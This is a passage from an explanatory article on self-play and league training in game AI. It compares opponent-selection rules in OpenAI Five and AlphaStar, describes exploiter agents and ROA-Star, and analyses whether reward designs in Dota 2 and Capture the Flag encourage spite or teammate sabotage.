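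Suppose the pool holds 100 versions with equal scores, so each has a 1% chance of being chosen. When the current agent beats one of them, that version's score falls by $0.01/(100 \times 0.01) = 0.01$, and its chance of being chosen falls from 1% to about 0.99%. If a version had only a 0.1% chance, its score would fall by ten times as much, $0.01/(100 \times 0.001) = 0.1$, and its chance would fall to about 0.09%.

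The larger penalty makes up for the smaller number of games. The system chooses version $i$ with probability $P_i$, and the current agent beats it with probability $x_i$. For each game against a past version, the average fall in version $i$'s score is therefore

$$P_i \times x_i \times \frac{\eta}{N P_i} = \frac{\eta x_i}{N}.$$

The $P_i$ cancels out. A version's score falls faster if the current agent beats it more often, however often the two actually meet.

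*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls OpenAI's method similar to PFSP and notes that both can favour opponents that are harder to beat. But PFSP uses current win rates to set the odds of picking each opponent, whereas OpenAI's scores accumulate over time. To see the difference, suppose the same three opponents start with equal scores and the agent goes on beating them 95%, 60% and 20% of the time.

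| Games against past versions | Opponent beaten 95% of the time | Opponent beaten 60% of the time | Opponent beaten 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 300 | 22% | 31% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 98% |

These shares are approximate, calculated from the average fall in each score. After 1,000 games they are close to those of PFSP with $p = 2$, but they continue to shift towards the hardest opponent, while PFSP's would stay fixed. In the real run, the agent kept improving and new versions were continually added, so the shares never had time to settle in this way.

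OpenAI's method is also slower to react when an agent forgets how to beat a past version. Suppose that after those 1,000 games the agent's win rate against the first opponent drops from 95% to 20%. The first and third opponents are now equally hard to beat, and PFSP would give them equal shares as soon as it had the new win rates. Under OpenAI's rule, the two scores fall at the same average speed, so the old gap of 2.5 points remains and the first opponent gets only about 8% as many games as the third. Scores never rise, so a past version can regain its share only as the other versions' scores fall.

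OpenAI's method is simpler to run than AlphaStar's. It keeps one number for each past version of the agent and updates it from ordinary training games, whereas AlphaStar keeps a table of win rates and needs extra games to maintain it.

The scores also give a rough record of progress. Berner and colleagues plotted each past version's chance of being chosen as an opponent at several points early in training. When the agent was improving quickly, the chance fell steeply for older versions, because the agent had learned to beat them. Later the system drew on many more past versions, which they take as a sign that the agent was improving more slowly.

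OpenAI Five played 20% of its games against past versions of agents, compared with at least 50% for AlphaStar's main agents. Its pool contained only its own earlier versions, with no exploiters trained to find its weaknesses. It is unknown whether a larger share of games against past versions would have helped. Berner and colleagues say they settled many details for historical reasons or after preliminary tests, without full ablations, and their published ablations do not compare ways of choosing opponents.

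### Later comparisons

Researchers still use both past opponents and leagues, but they don't always choose opponents by win rate. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws opponents from the agent's own past versions 75% of the time and favours the more recent ones. The rest come from a fixed league of 20 policies, including four that learned to drive fast laps without taking opponents into account. Recent versions are usually stronger, so favouring them is easier than measuring which opponents are hard to beat, but it would miss an old version that the agent had forgotten how to handle.

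Direct tests of PFSP in smaller games have given weaker results than AlphaStar's ablation. *Syllabus* (2024), which describes a software library for choosing training tasks and opponents, compares self-play, FSP and PFSP in the game LaserTag. All three did about equally well against an opponent that moved at random. This is a poor test of forgetting, because an agent can forget how to beat several good strategies and still beat random play. Training was also short, lasting 4,000 updates with a new past version added only every 800, and *Syllabus* suggests that longer training may be necessary.

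*FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) provides a better test, using a simple two-player fighting game with the cyclic structure of rock-paper-scissors. Its PFSP agent played against its current version in 80% of games, as OpenAI Five did, and in the rest against one of up to 16 past versions, chosen with AlphaStar's hard weighting at $p = 0.5$. The researchers trained five agents with this method and five with each of three others, two of which were ordinary self-play with different exploration settings.

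On average, the PFSP agents beat the agents from all three other methods. To test exploitability, McDonald and colleagues then trained new opponents to beat each finished agent. Against these opponents, the PFSP agents did not do significantly better than the ordinary self-play agents. The playing strength result is roughly what one would expect from AlphaStar's ablation, but the exploitability test does not clearly support the idea that PFSP makes an agent harder to exploit.

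McDonald and colleagues warn that they tuned the methods only roughly and make no definitive claim about which is better. With five agents per method, they could also have missed a moderate difference. They also used a mild form of PFSP. At $p = 0.5$, an opponent that the agent beats 95% of the time gets 13% of the past-version games in the three-opponent example, compared with 0.3% at $p = 2$. Past versions made up only a fifth of their agents' games, so hard opponents influenced training much less than they could have influenced AlphaStar's main agents.

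## What did AlphaStar's exploiter agents do, and did they help?

AlphaStar's exploiters supplied the new counter-strategies that PFSP could not produce by itself. Main exploiters trained to beat the main agents, and league exploiters trained to beat the whole league.

### Three types of agent

Vinyals and colleagues gave each of the three races one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. All twelve agents had the same computing power but differed in the rules below.

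| | Main agents (3) | Main exploiters (3) | League exploiters (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 35% self-play, 50% PFSP against all past players, 15% past main exploiters and older main agents they can no longer beat | Current main agents, or past copies of them if the exploiter rarely wins | All past players, chosen by PFSP |
| When a frozen copy joins the league | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating all players in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
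| Reset to the network trained on human games | Never | After every frozen copy | After a frozen copy, with a 25% chance |

At 50,000 steps a second, 2 billion steps take about 11 hours. A main exploiter therefore had at most about 22 hours to find a weakness before it started again. A league exploiter stored an average of four copies between resets, which took just under two days if each copy used the full time limit. The main agents kept learning for all 44 days.

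Most exploiters probably ran out of time before they reached 70%. By the earlier estimate, the main agents stored roughly 260 players. Over the same period, the time limits alone would have added about 520 copies of the league exploiters and 130 of the main exploiters, bringing the total to about 910. The actual total was almost 900. If exploiters had often succeeded well before the limit, the league would have held many more players. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) describes a main exploiter as joining the opponent pool once it has converged, but one that reached the time limit was added whether or not it had converged.

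A copy that fell short of 70% could still be useful. Under PFSP with $p = 2$, an opponent that beats the main agent in half their games has 100 times the weight of one that wins 5% of them.

Vinyals and colleagues state that the three types of agent differ only in their opponents, when their frozen copies are made and how likely they are to be reset. An exploiter received the same reward for winning as a main agent, with no bonus for finding a weakness or playing in a new way. It specialised because of the opponents it had to beat. Suppose a risky early attack wins 75% of games against the main agents but only 30% against everyone else. The attack is worth learning for a main exploiter, which plays only the main agents, but would be a poor choice for a main agent, which has to beat the whole league.

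The word "only" is slightly too strong, because Vinyals and colleagues report in the same paper that they also rewarded the main agents for following strategies sampled from human games. This encouraged the main agents to practise a range of strategies, so the choice of opponents may not explain all of the difference in how the agent types played.

DeepMind's October 2019 post compares exploiters to friends who help a player train by exposing flaws in the player's game. That comparison describes the purpose of the design, but the exploiter was rewarded for winning its own games, not for any later improvement in the main agent.

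An AlphaStar exploiter could stay in training even if it lost to most of the league, unlike the specialist in the Capture the Flag example.

### Easier opponents for struggling exploiters

A main exploiter that has just been reset plays like a fairly good human and may lose almost every game to a current main agent. When an exploiter had less than a 20% chance of winning, Vinyals and colleagues therefore had it play past copies of the main agents, chosen with the variance weighting.

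The phrase "half of the time" in the paper's description of this rule can be read in two ways. A struggling exploiter may have played past copies in half its games and the current main agents in the rest. Or every exploiter may have played past copies in half its games, and a struggling one in all of them.

DeepMind also released pseudocode, an outline of the program. A developer who worked from it published a version of the matchmaking code in *Setting `policies_to_train` on a per-episode granularity*, a post on the forum for the software library Ray. In the final version, an exploiter plays past copies whenever its win rate is below 10%, with no "half of the time" rule. DI-engine's reimplementation also uses only a minimum win rate. This indirect evidence suggests that an exploiter with a low win rate played only past copies and that the threshold may have been lower than the paper states.

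Under this rule, an exploiter that stays below the threshold may spend its whole training period learning to beat old main agents, whose weaknesses the current ones may no longer have.

The forum post also says that the league kept weak exploiters from distorting the main agents' training by setting up each game for one agent and letting only that agent learn from it. When a main exploiter played a current main agent in a game set up for the exploiter, only the exploiter's parameters changed. The main agent learned from games in which the system had picked an opponent for it.

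In the developer's first attempt, both sides learned from every game. The exploiter fell behind, and the main agent learned to take advantage of its mistakes with strategies that would have failed against stronger opponents. The developer reports better results after letting only one side learn from each game. This is one person's experience with a different game, but it shows why adding a weak exploiter could make a main agent worse.

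### From an exploit to its repair

DeepMind's October 2019 post illustrates the purpose of exploiters with three StarCraft units, Void Rays, Stalkers and Immortals, that counter each other as in rock-paper-scissors. It does not follow an actual exploit through training, but readers can work out from the rules what would happen to one.

Suppose the Protoss main agent relies on ground units and defends poorly against Void Rays, which fly. Self-play may not expose this weakness because, as Vinyals and colleagues point out, an agent skilled with ground units will usually do worse when it first tries flying ones, so ordinary training pushes it back towards ground units. An exploiter starts from the network trained on human games, which can build every unit.

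At first, the exploiter loses almost every game to the current main agents, so it practises against their older copies. Once it beats those often enough, it moves on to the current agents. It wins more often when it builds Void Rays early, so training makes it do this more often. After 4 billion steps, it beats the Protoss main agent in 80% of games but the Terran and Zerg main agents in only 40%. It has not beaten all three in more than 70% of games, but it has reached the time limit, so a copy of it joins the league anyway. The exploiter then returns to its starting point.

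The Protoss main agent now has a difficult new opponent. Suppose the league holds 100 other players, and the main agent beats each of them 95% of the time. With $p = 2$, their combined weight is $100 \times 0.05^2 = 0.25$, while the new player's weight is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The new player therefore gets 72% of the PFSP games, or 36% of all the main agent's games.

It also gets the 15% of games set aside for strong past exploiters and forgotten opponents. In the forum post's code, these games go to past main exploiters that win more than 70% of games against the main agent. The table shows how the main agent's schedule changes as the agent learns a defence.

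| Main agent's win rate against the new player | Share of all its games against that player |
|---|---|
| 20% | 51% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 2% |

The main agent spends half of its training on the exploit while the exploit works, and almost none once it has learned to counter it. The frozen player that uses the exploit stays in the league. If the main agent later forgets its defence, its win rate against that player falls and it trains against that player again.

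Meanwhile, the exploiter is training again from the same starting point. It may rediscover the Void Ray attack, but the attack now wins fewer games, so training is more likely to produce a different strategy.

League exploiters went through a similar cycle but targeted the whole league. Vinyals and colleagues intended them to find strategies that no player in the league could beat. Such a strategy might still be easy to counter, but the main exploiters did not test this because they did not train against the league exploiters.

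### Individual objectives in the January 2019 league

DeepMind had used a different league for the first public version of AlphaStar, announced in January 2019. That version had beaten each of the professional players Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. It played only Protoss against Protoss on one map, and its league ran for 14 days.

According to DeepMind's post of that month, each agent in this league had its own learning objective, which changed during training. An agent might have to beat one particular competitor, or beat a range of competitors while building more of a particular unit. In the later league, the agents' roles were fixed, and an exploiter needed no instruction about which units to build.

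New agents in the January league branched from existing ones and inherited their parameters, while the originals stayed in the league as frozen opponents. This is closer to Capture the Flag than the later league is, but DeepMind's post does not describe a rule for choosing parents by rank, and a new branch did not overwrite a losing agent.

For the earlier matches against professionals, DeepMind drew agents from the league's Nash distribution, so a player facing AlphaStar five times could meet different agents with different strategies. In the later version, one main agent per race had to handle every opponent by itself, so its weaknesses mattered more.

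It is hard to tell which league worked better because the later version also played all three races, saw the game through a camera view as humans do, and had stricter limits on how fast it could act.

### Did exploiters improve the results?

Vinyals and colleagues tested the exploiters by training three leagues, one with main agents alone, one with main exploiters added, and one with both kinds of exploiter. They rated the main agents against the fixed set of 57 test agents described earlier, and also compared the leagues as whole populations.

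| Agents in the league | Main agent's Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| All three types | 1,824 | 62% |

The two kinds of exploiter together added 284 Elo points, far more than the 21 points that came from adding PFSP to self-play. An agent with a 284-point lead wins about 67% of games by the formula Vinyals and colleagues published, or about 84% by the usual Elo formula.

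Relative population performance measures how well one league does against another when each plays its best mixture of agents. Let $P_{ij}$ be the chance that agent $i$ from league A beats agent $j$ from league B. The measure is

$$\text{RPP}(A, B) = \sum_i \sum_j p_i \, P_{ij} \, q_j,$$

where $p_i$ and $q_j$ are the shares of each agent in the two leagues' Nash equilibrium mixtures. A result of 50% means that the leagues are evenly matched.

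Suppose league A contains rock and scissors, league B contains rock and paper, and a draw counts as half a win. A's best mixture is two-thirds rock and one-third scissors, B's is two-thirds rock and one-third paper, and A scores 33%. More copies of rock would not help A, since it can already play rock as often as needed. Adding paper raises A's score to 67%, because A can now beat rock. A league therefore scores higher on this measure when it has strategies that its rival can't counter.

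This makes the measure more useful for judging a population than for judging its main agent. A league with exploiters can include them in its mixture, so its score may rise even if its main agent has not improved. The paper also defines the measure as a comparison between two leagues, but it gives a single figure for each of the three leagues without naming the opposing league.

The Elo ratings are better evidence about the main agents, though part of the test may have favoured the full league. Twenty of the 57 test agents were early league exploiters from AlphaStar's main training run. A main agent that trained with league exploiters had practised against similar opponents, which may explain some of the last 131 points gained. None of the test agents was a main exploiter, so this problem does not affect the earlier gain of 153 points.

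Computing power is another possible explanation. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* notes that training the three agent types requires much more computation. The ablation used one race, and in the full league each race had one main agent and three exploiters. If the ablation kept these numbers, its complete league had four times as many learning agents as its league with only a main agent. Vinyals and colleagues did not compare the complete league with four main agents, or with one main agent trained four times as long. The exploiters helped, but it's unclear whether they were the best use of the extra computing power.

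The test was also short. It ran for 10 billion steps, which gave each main exploiter only two full training periods of 4 billion steps and half of another. It shows that exploiters were useful early on, when their targets were still fairly weak, but it provides little evidence about their value after several weeks.

### Why did the main exploiters get weaker?

Over the 44 days of the full run, the main agents steadily improved while new main exploiters became weaker. Vinyals and colleagues take this decline as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. They also cite the main agents' better results against strategies held out from training.

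The decline alone could mean that the targets had few weaknesses left, or that the exploiters couldn't find them in the time available. Every main exploiter started from the same network, which had learned from human games, and trained for at most 4 billion steps. By the end, its targets had trained for about 190 billion. Even if its plan would work in principle, an exploiter with 22 hours of training may lack the skill to carry it out and lose the fighting before the plan has any effect.

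The ratings fit this explanation. Vinyals and colleagues rated all players against the entire league, so early and late exploiters faced the same opponents. The later ones did worse, despite having the same starting point and time limit. If the main agents had few weaknesses left, that would explain why later exploiters beat them less often. It wouldn't so easily explain why those exploiters played worse against everyone, unless hard targets also made it difficult for them to learn. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a smaller StarCraft II league, reports that exploiters that kept training stayed competitive with its main agent.

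Huang, Wu and colleagues test this more directly in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023). Their team at the Chinese technology company Tencent built its own version of AlphaStar's league and saw the same decline. After ten days of training, they tested the main agent against every player from that league and from ROA-Star, their improved version. The agent won 70.2% of games on average but only 1% against its toughest opponent.

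In this copy of AlphaStar, the exploiters had weakened, but the main agent could still lose almost every game to some opponent. Huang and colleagues do not name that opponent. If it came from the ROA-Star league, as seems likely, it had a way of winning that AlphaStar's exploiters had not found. It may also have been stronger overall, so the 1% is not a pure measure of exploitability.

Huang and colleagues trained their copy of AlphaStar on a much smaller scale than the original. At 11,000 steps a second, its main agent had completed about 10 billion steps after ten days, or 5% of AlphaStar's training. They also cut the time limits for exploiters in ROA-Star to a tenth of AlphaStar's. If they used the same limits in their copy of AlphaStar, its exploiters had even less chance to learn.

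The result still shows that a main agent isn't necessarily robust just because its exploiters are weak. Grandmaster players also beat the original AlphaStar with uncommon strategies in some of its online games. A better test, which Vinyals and colleagues don't report, would be to freeze the final main agent and train new opponents against it until they stopped improving, much as McDonald and colleagues did in their fighting game.

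### Giving exploiters a goal

Huang and colleagues suspected that AlphaStar's exploiters failed because they had to search the whole range of strategies without direction. In ROA-Star, the researchers gave most exploiters a human strategy to follow. Each strategy was a build order, which lists the first 20 buildings and units, and a summary of what the player built and researched over the whole game. The researchers chose 193 strategies from about 121,000 human games.

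The exploiters have two kinds of goal. An exploitative exploiter starts as a copy of the current main agent and practises one of the strategies the main agent wins with most often. It already plays well, so it can look for small flaws in how the main agent controls its units. An explorative exploiter starts from the network trained on human games and learns a strategy the main agent carries out poorly. It looks for larger weaknesses, such as vulnerability to an attack the main agent has rarely seen.

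At each reset, an exploiter had a 50% chance of becoming explorative, a 30% chance of becoming exploitative and a 20% chance of having no goal. The exploitative kind copied a stronger agent's parameters, as in Capture the Flag, but its role determined what it copied, whereas Capture the Flag used a comparison of ratings.

Unusual strategies were hard to teach. AlphaStar had rewarded its main agents for building roughly what the chosen strategy required. Huang and colleagues found that an agent could collect much of this reward by building the common units without the crucial ones. They therefore rewarded an explorative exploiter for each correct item only until its first mistake, and added a training signal that pushed it towards the item it had missed.

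The test covered six rarely used strategies. With AlphaStar's reward, the exploiters never completed the last item of any build order. With the new method, they completed the last item 50% to 80% of the time after completing all the earlier ones.

The next table compares the two leagues after ten days of training with the same computing power. The diversity score is based on what the exploiters built and researched, and it is close to zero when many of them play alike.

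| Measure | Copy of AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's lowest win rate against any player | 1% | 44% |
| Main agent's average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Relative population performance against the other league | 22% | 78% |
| Diversity of the exploiters | 0.002 | 0.229 |

Besides changing the exploiters, ROA-Star trained its agents to predict the opponent's strategy from what they could see, and rewarded them for scouting that improved the prediction. The results in the table reflect both changes.

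In shorter, five-day tests, Huang and colleagues added the new exploiters to AlphaStar without the other changes. The main agent became stronger than with exploiters that followed randomly chosen strategies. Explorative exploiters alone also worked better than random ones, and adding exploitative ones helped further. This supports choosing the exploiters' goals based on the main agent's strengths and weaknesses, although the tests covered only Protoss on one map.

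Even with goals, exploiters seldom reached the 70% target before the time limit. In ROA-Star's full 50-day run, the main exploiter stored 113 copies, while the time limit alone would have produced about 110. The improvement was in the exploiters' strength when their time ran out. Huang and colleagues found that the main agent always had some evenly matched opponents in the ROA-Star league, while in their reproduction of AlphaStar the exploiters fell behind.

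Rewards can also direct exploiters without examples from human games. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) suggests training two exploiters in a simulated football game, one rewarded for attacking, to test the main agent's defence, and one rewarded for defending, to test its attack. This is simpler than ROA-Star's method, but the designers must know beforehand where weaknesses might be.

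## Which behaviours were rewarded, and was harming a rival ever rewarded for its own sake?

Winning a competitive game usually involves harming opponents. AlphaStar destroys armies, OpenAI Five kills heroes, and the Capture the Flag agents send opponents back to their base. An agent may do these things only because they help it win. It acts out of spite if it accepts a lower score for itself to lower a rival's score. Whether training encourages spite depends on which outcomes are rewarded.

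### Own score or score difference

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions with the following results.

| Action | Agent's score | Rival's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| B | +1 | −2 | +3 |

An agent that maximises its own score picks A, but one that maximises its lead over its rival picks B, giving up 2 points to leave the rival 5 points worse off.

Many objectives lie between these two. If $u_{\text{self}}$ and $u_{\text{rival}}$ are the two scores, an agent could maximise

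$$u_{\text{self}} - \lambda\, u_{\text{rival}},$$

where $\lambda = 0$ means caring only about its own score and $\lambda = 1$ means caring about the difference. Action B is better when $1 + 2\lambda > 3 - 3\lambda$, so any $\lambda$ above 0.4 is enough.

Actions like B cannot exist in a two-sided game where the only payoff is the result. If the scores are zero-sum, then $u_{\text{rival}} = -u_{\text{self}}$, and

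$$u_{\text{self}} - \lambda\, u_{\text{rival}} = (1 + \lambda)\, u_{\text{self}}.$$

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which action is best. An agent that wants to win therefore plays the same way as one that wants its rival to lose.

This only works if the scores add up to the same total in every game. In football leagues they don't, because a win gives 3 points to one side and a draw gives 1 to each. Suppose a team can settle for a draw or take a gamble that wins 40% of the time and otherwise loses. The gamble earns it 1.2 points on average, compared with 1 for the draw, but leaves it 0.6 points behind its opponent on average. A team maximising its own points would therefore gamble, while one maximising its lead over the opponent would take the draw. The argument also fails with a third player, because an agent could then lower its own score to hurt one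 rival while the other benefits.

### AlphaStar rewarded the result and human-like play

AlphaStar's match reward fits the two-sided case exactly, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Agents, including the exploiters, got no separate reward for killing units or destroying buildings, so they gained from destroying an army only if this improved their chance of winning.

With the other terms, Vinyals and colleagues rewarded the main agents for following a strategy sampled from a human game. They compared build orders by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into another. They compared the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared over the whole game by Hamming distance, the number of entries where two lists differ. If the human player had built Stalkers and Immortals and the agent built Stalkers and Void Rays, the lists would differ in two entries, Immortals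 and Void Rays.

Each kind of imitation reward was active with a probability of 25%. Training also penalised the agents when their action probabilities moved away from those of the network trained on human games.

The imitation terms can conflict with winning, since an agent that follows a weak human strategy may earn more imitation reward while losing more games. But they gave AlphaStar no reason to harm a rival, because they depend only on the agent's own play. Two agents can both follow their assigned strategies in the same game, and neither earns more imitation reward by stopping the other.

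### OpenAI Five rewarded events during the game

OpenAI Five's rewards were much more detailed. Berner and colleagues set them at the start of the project, using the team's knowledge of Dota 2, and made only small changes later. The table shows some of the rewards.

| Event | Points | Who received them |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
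| Destroying one of the first towers | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Losing the courier, which carries items to the heroes | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero that gained it |
| Gaining 100 experience | 0.2 | The hero that gained it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero that made the kill |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that died |
| Denying a creep | 0.15 | The hero that denied it |

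Berner and colleagues subtracted 0.6 from the reward for killing an enemy because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the total would otherwise have been too large. Denying, which human players do routinely, means killing one of your own side's creeps, the small soldiers that walk towards the enemy base, before an enemy can profit from killing it. Denying is the only entry in the table that directly rewards an agent for depriving a rival of something it could have had.

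Three further rules changed these points before the agent learned from them. The first reduced the rewards for later events, because heroes grow stronger and earn rewards faster as the game goes on. Berner and colleagues multiplied every reward except the one for winning by $0.6^{T/10}$, where $T$ is the number of minutes played. Destroying a barracks after 30 minutes therefore earned about 1.3 points instead of 6.

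The second rule divided rewards within a team. If $\rho_i$ is hero $i$'s own reward and $\bar\rho$ is the average over its team, the hero received

$$(1 - \tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho.$$

OpenAI called $\tau$ "team spirit". When $\tau$ was 0, each hero kept its own rewards, and when it was 1, all five shared them equally. Berner and colleagues wanted the heroes to work for the whole team, but individual rewards made it easier for each hero to learn the effects of its own actions, so the researchers started $\tau$ at 0.3 and raised it to 1 over the run. Individual rewards also gave heroes a reason to compete with their teammates, and early bots learned to steal kills from one another.

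The third rule subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. Sharing within a team does not change its average, so the final reward was

$$r_i = (1 - \tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho - \bar\rho_{\text{enemy}}.$$

Suppose a hero kills an enemy early in the game and gains 250 gold and 200 experience. Its own reward is $1.5 + 0.4 - 0.6 = 1.3$, and the victim gets −1 for dying. The final rewards, excluding the effect of health lost in the fight, are as follows.

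| Hero | Reward with $\tau = 0$ | Reward with $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| The killer | 1.50 | 0.46 |
| Each of the killer's four teammates | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| The victim | −1.26 | −0.46 |
| Each of the victim's four teammates | −0.26 | −0.46 |

The ten rewards add up to zero in both columns.

### Why OpenAI subtracted the other team's reward

OpenAI (2018) said in a post about an earlier version of the system that it did this "to prevent the agents from finding positive-sum situations". Berner and colleagues later added that only one team can win, so whatever benefits one team must hurt the other.

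Only one team can win, but both can collect gold. Suppose both teams avoid fighting and each hero collects 400 gold a minute. If the other team's rewards were not subtracted, every hero would earn about 19 points for gold alone in the first ten minutes, far more than the 5 points for winning. In self-play, the same network controls both teams, so it could learn to keep such a truce from both sides. With the subtraction, equal gains cancel and the truce earns no net reward for gold. OpenAI described this as a precaution, so it is unclear whether any of its agents had stopped fighting.

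Measured in the original points, the subtraction did reward agents for spite. Suppose an action costs one hero $c$ points and costs the enemy team $h$ points in total. The action raises that hero's final reward when

$$h > (5 - 4\tau)\,c.$$

At a team spirit of 0.3, a hero gains by giving up 1 point if the enemies lose more than 3.8 points in total. At a team spirit of 1, the enemies only have to lose more than 1 point, so the team would choose action B in the earlier example.

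For example, each hero on a team loses 2 points when the team's courier dies, and there is no explicit reward for killing the other team's courier. But after the subtraction, each hero on the other team gains 2 points when the courier dies, or 1.2 points if it dies after ten minutes.

This kind of harm is usually also good strategy. Gold matters in Dota 2 because it makes one team stronger than the other. A team with 12,000 gold against 8,000 is usually in a better position than a team with 15,000 against 15,000. The subtraction therefore brought the rewards closer to the aim of winning.

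The risk came from the sizes of the rewards, which were human guesses. After ten minutes, killing a courier earned 1.2 points, while destroying one of the first towers earned 1.35. If the tower contributes much more to winning, an agent following these rewards would hunt couriers too often, harming its rival more than was useful because the designers had overvalued that harm.

Some of the points were temporary. A hero that fell from full health to half health lost about 0.56 points, and its enemies gained the same amount between them. Healing reversed these changes, apart from the effects of time. This resembles potential-based shaping, a method that rewards changes in how good a position is, so that an agent cannot gain reward by repeatedly leaving and returning to the same position. The method guarantees that the added rewards leave the best strategy unchanged, but Berner and colleagues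 say they followed it only loosely, so the guarantee does not apply. For example, heroes kept the points for gold they had earned even if they later lost the gold.

### Could the agents have learned from winning alone?

Rewarding only the result would have removed any risk of overvaluing harm, and OpenAI tried this twice. For its earlier agent, which played one-on-one Dota 2, training took about ten times as long and stalled for a while in the middle. The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, the level of semi-professional players, while the best agent trained with the detailed rewards reached 90.

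Berner and colleagues also ran a small test in the five-player game, in which the agent valued rewards up to about an hour away instead of the usual three minutes. To their surprise, it reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, well above the roughly 100 of a hand-written program. It learned much more slowly than an agent with the usual rewards and played the opening less well, but it learned to coordinate fights near the end of the game.

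More recent work suggests that detailed rewards are less necessary. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for a strategy game in which players expand their territory and try to capture the enemy general. The agent reached superhuman play with rewards only for wins and losses, even though its training games lasted about 730 turns on average.

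In a smaller comparison with four training runs for each kind of reward, agents trained with potential-based shaping were 150 Elo points ahead of agents trained without it after 24 hours. After 48 hours the lead had fallen to 90 points, and the best run without shaping had a higher rating than two of the four runs with it. The researchers expect the gap to shrink further with more training, but they tested only up to 48 hours.

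Shaping had mattered more for an earlier Generals.io agent. Without it, the agent settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit, and the shaped version won 71.9% of games against the unshaped one. The unshaped agent had no reward for harming its opponent beyond the reward for winning. It still played aggressively, even though this was a poor way to win, so aggressive play is weak evidence of spite.

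### What the Capture the Flag agents came to value

The Capture the Flag agents could not learn from results alone, so their internal rewards covered 13 events. Nine were capturing, picking up or returning a flag, counted separately for the agent, its teammate and its opponents. The other four were tagging an opponent and being tagged, each counted separately by whether the tagged player was carrying a flag.

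These rewards made harming a rival valuable in itself, at least while an agent was learning its policy. An agent received its reward for a tag whether or not the tag helped its team. The outer level could not remove this reward, so every agent always had some reason to tag.

Selection limited how far an agent's rewards could favour tagging over winning. Suppose an agent gets 2 points for a tag and 6 for a capture. Ten tags would earn it more than three captures, so it might spend the match hunting opponents while the other team wins. Its rating would then fall, and it could end up copying an agent with a better balance of rewards.

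Jaderberg and colleagues found that during training, the weight for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture roughly doubled, while the weight for picking up the flag fell. Someone could read this as the population becoming more spiteful, since two of the changes made an opponent's success or failure matter more.

But all three changes also make sense for an agent that only needs to win. A tag removes a defender for a while or makes an attacker drop the flag. A conceded capture cancels out one of the team's own. Picking up the flag is useful mainly as a step towards capturing it, so a reward for picking it up helps a beginner more than an agent that already knows how to capture flags.

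Chance may also have played a part. The initial weights varied so widely that the population's typical weight could double just because a few agents with larger weights survived early on. Copies inherited the policy along with the weights, so a high tagging weight could also spread because the agent that had it navigated the map well. Researchers could test whether the high weight itself helped by training otherwise identical agents with half the tagging weight and checking whether they won less often.

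Early in training, the agents often camped in the opponents' base. A captured flag returns to that base, where a waiting agent can pick it up at once, so camping had a use even though it could look like harassment. Following a teammate became common and then declined. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the decline to agents learning to cooperate in more complementary ways, such as doing different jobs in different places. Late in training, agents defended their home base more. An agent that cared mainly about hurting opponents would have less reason to divide the work with its teammates.

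Results on the fetch task are further evidence, because the task has no opponents to harm. The full FTW agents, which were trained on Capture the Flag, scored 37 flags per match, compared with 44 for agents trained on fetch itself and 14 for scripted bots. The FTW agents reached 84% of the fetch-trained agents' score in a game where tagging and defending were useless, so they had clearly learned to pursue flags for their own team.

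This does not rule out spite. An agent could be trying both to capture flags and to harm its opponents, and a test without opponents cannot reveal the second aim. The gap of seven flags is not evidence of spite either, because the specialists had practised the task more. A useful test would have to let an agent give up some of its own success to harm another player.

### Could it pay to sabotage a teammate?

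Capture the Flag agents competed with their teammates for survival, but under the rating rule, making a teammate look bad would probably not have helped an agent survive. This conclusion comes from analysing the rule, not from an experiment.

The system added teammates' ratings together, so a match result moved both ratings in the same direction by the same amount. If one of four equally rated agents blocks its teammate's path and makes their team lose, the blocker and its teammate might each drop 4 points, and each opponent might gain 4.

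| The saboteur compared with | Change in its relative rating |
|---|---|
| Its teammate | 0 |
| Each of the two opponents | −8 |
| Each of the 26 agents that did not play | −4 |

The saboteur gets no closer to replacing its teammate, but moves closer to being replaced by each of the other agents. Sabotaging every teammate would be worse for it, because it would lose ground in every match it played, while any other agent would be its teammate in only about one match in 29. Most of the loss in rating would soon fall on the saboteur.

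The internal rewards didn't encourage agents to harm their teammates either. An agent's reward for a teammate's captures was always positive. It could still be smaller than the reward for the agent's own captures, so an agent might race a better-placed teammate to the flag. That would be selfish, but the harm to the teammate would be a side effect. Racing the teammate would also lower the agent's rating if it made the team lose matches.

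Sabotage could be rewarded if selection compared teammates by their individual scores. An agent that took a flag from its teammate would then improve its score relative to that teammate's, even if the team did worse. Individual rewards of this kind led to OpenAI Five's early kill-stealing, although its heroes all used the same network and did not compete for survival.

In a survey, people who played alongside the Capture the Flag agents rated them as more collaborative than human participants. This fits the analysis, but the players would probably not have noticed subtle sabotage, and the agents had no special reason to sabotage humans.

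### Relative objectives in games where both sides can gain

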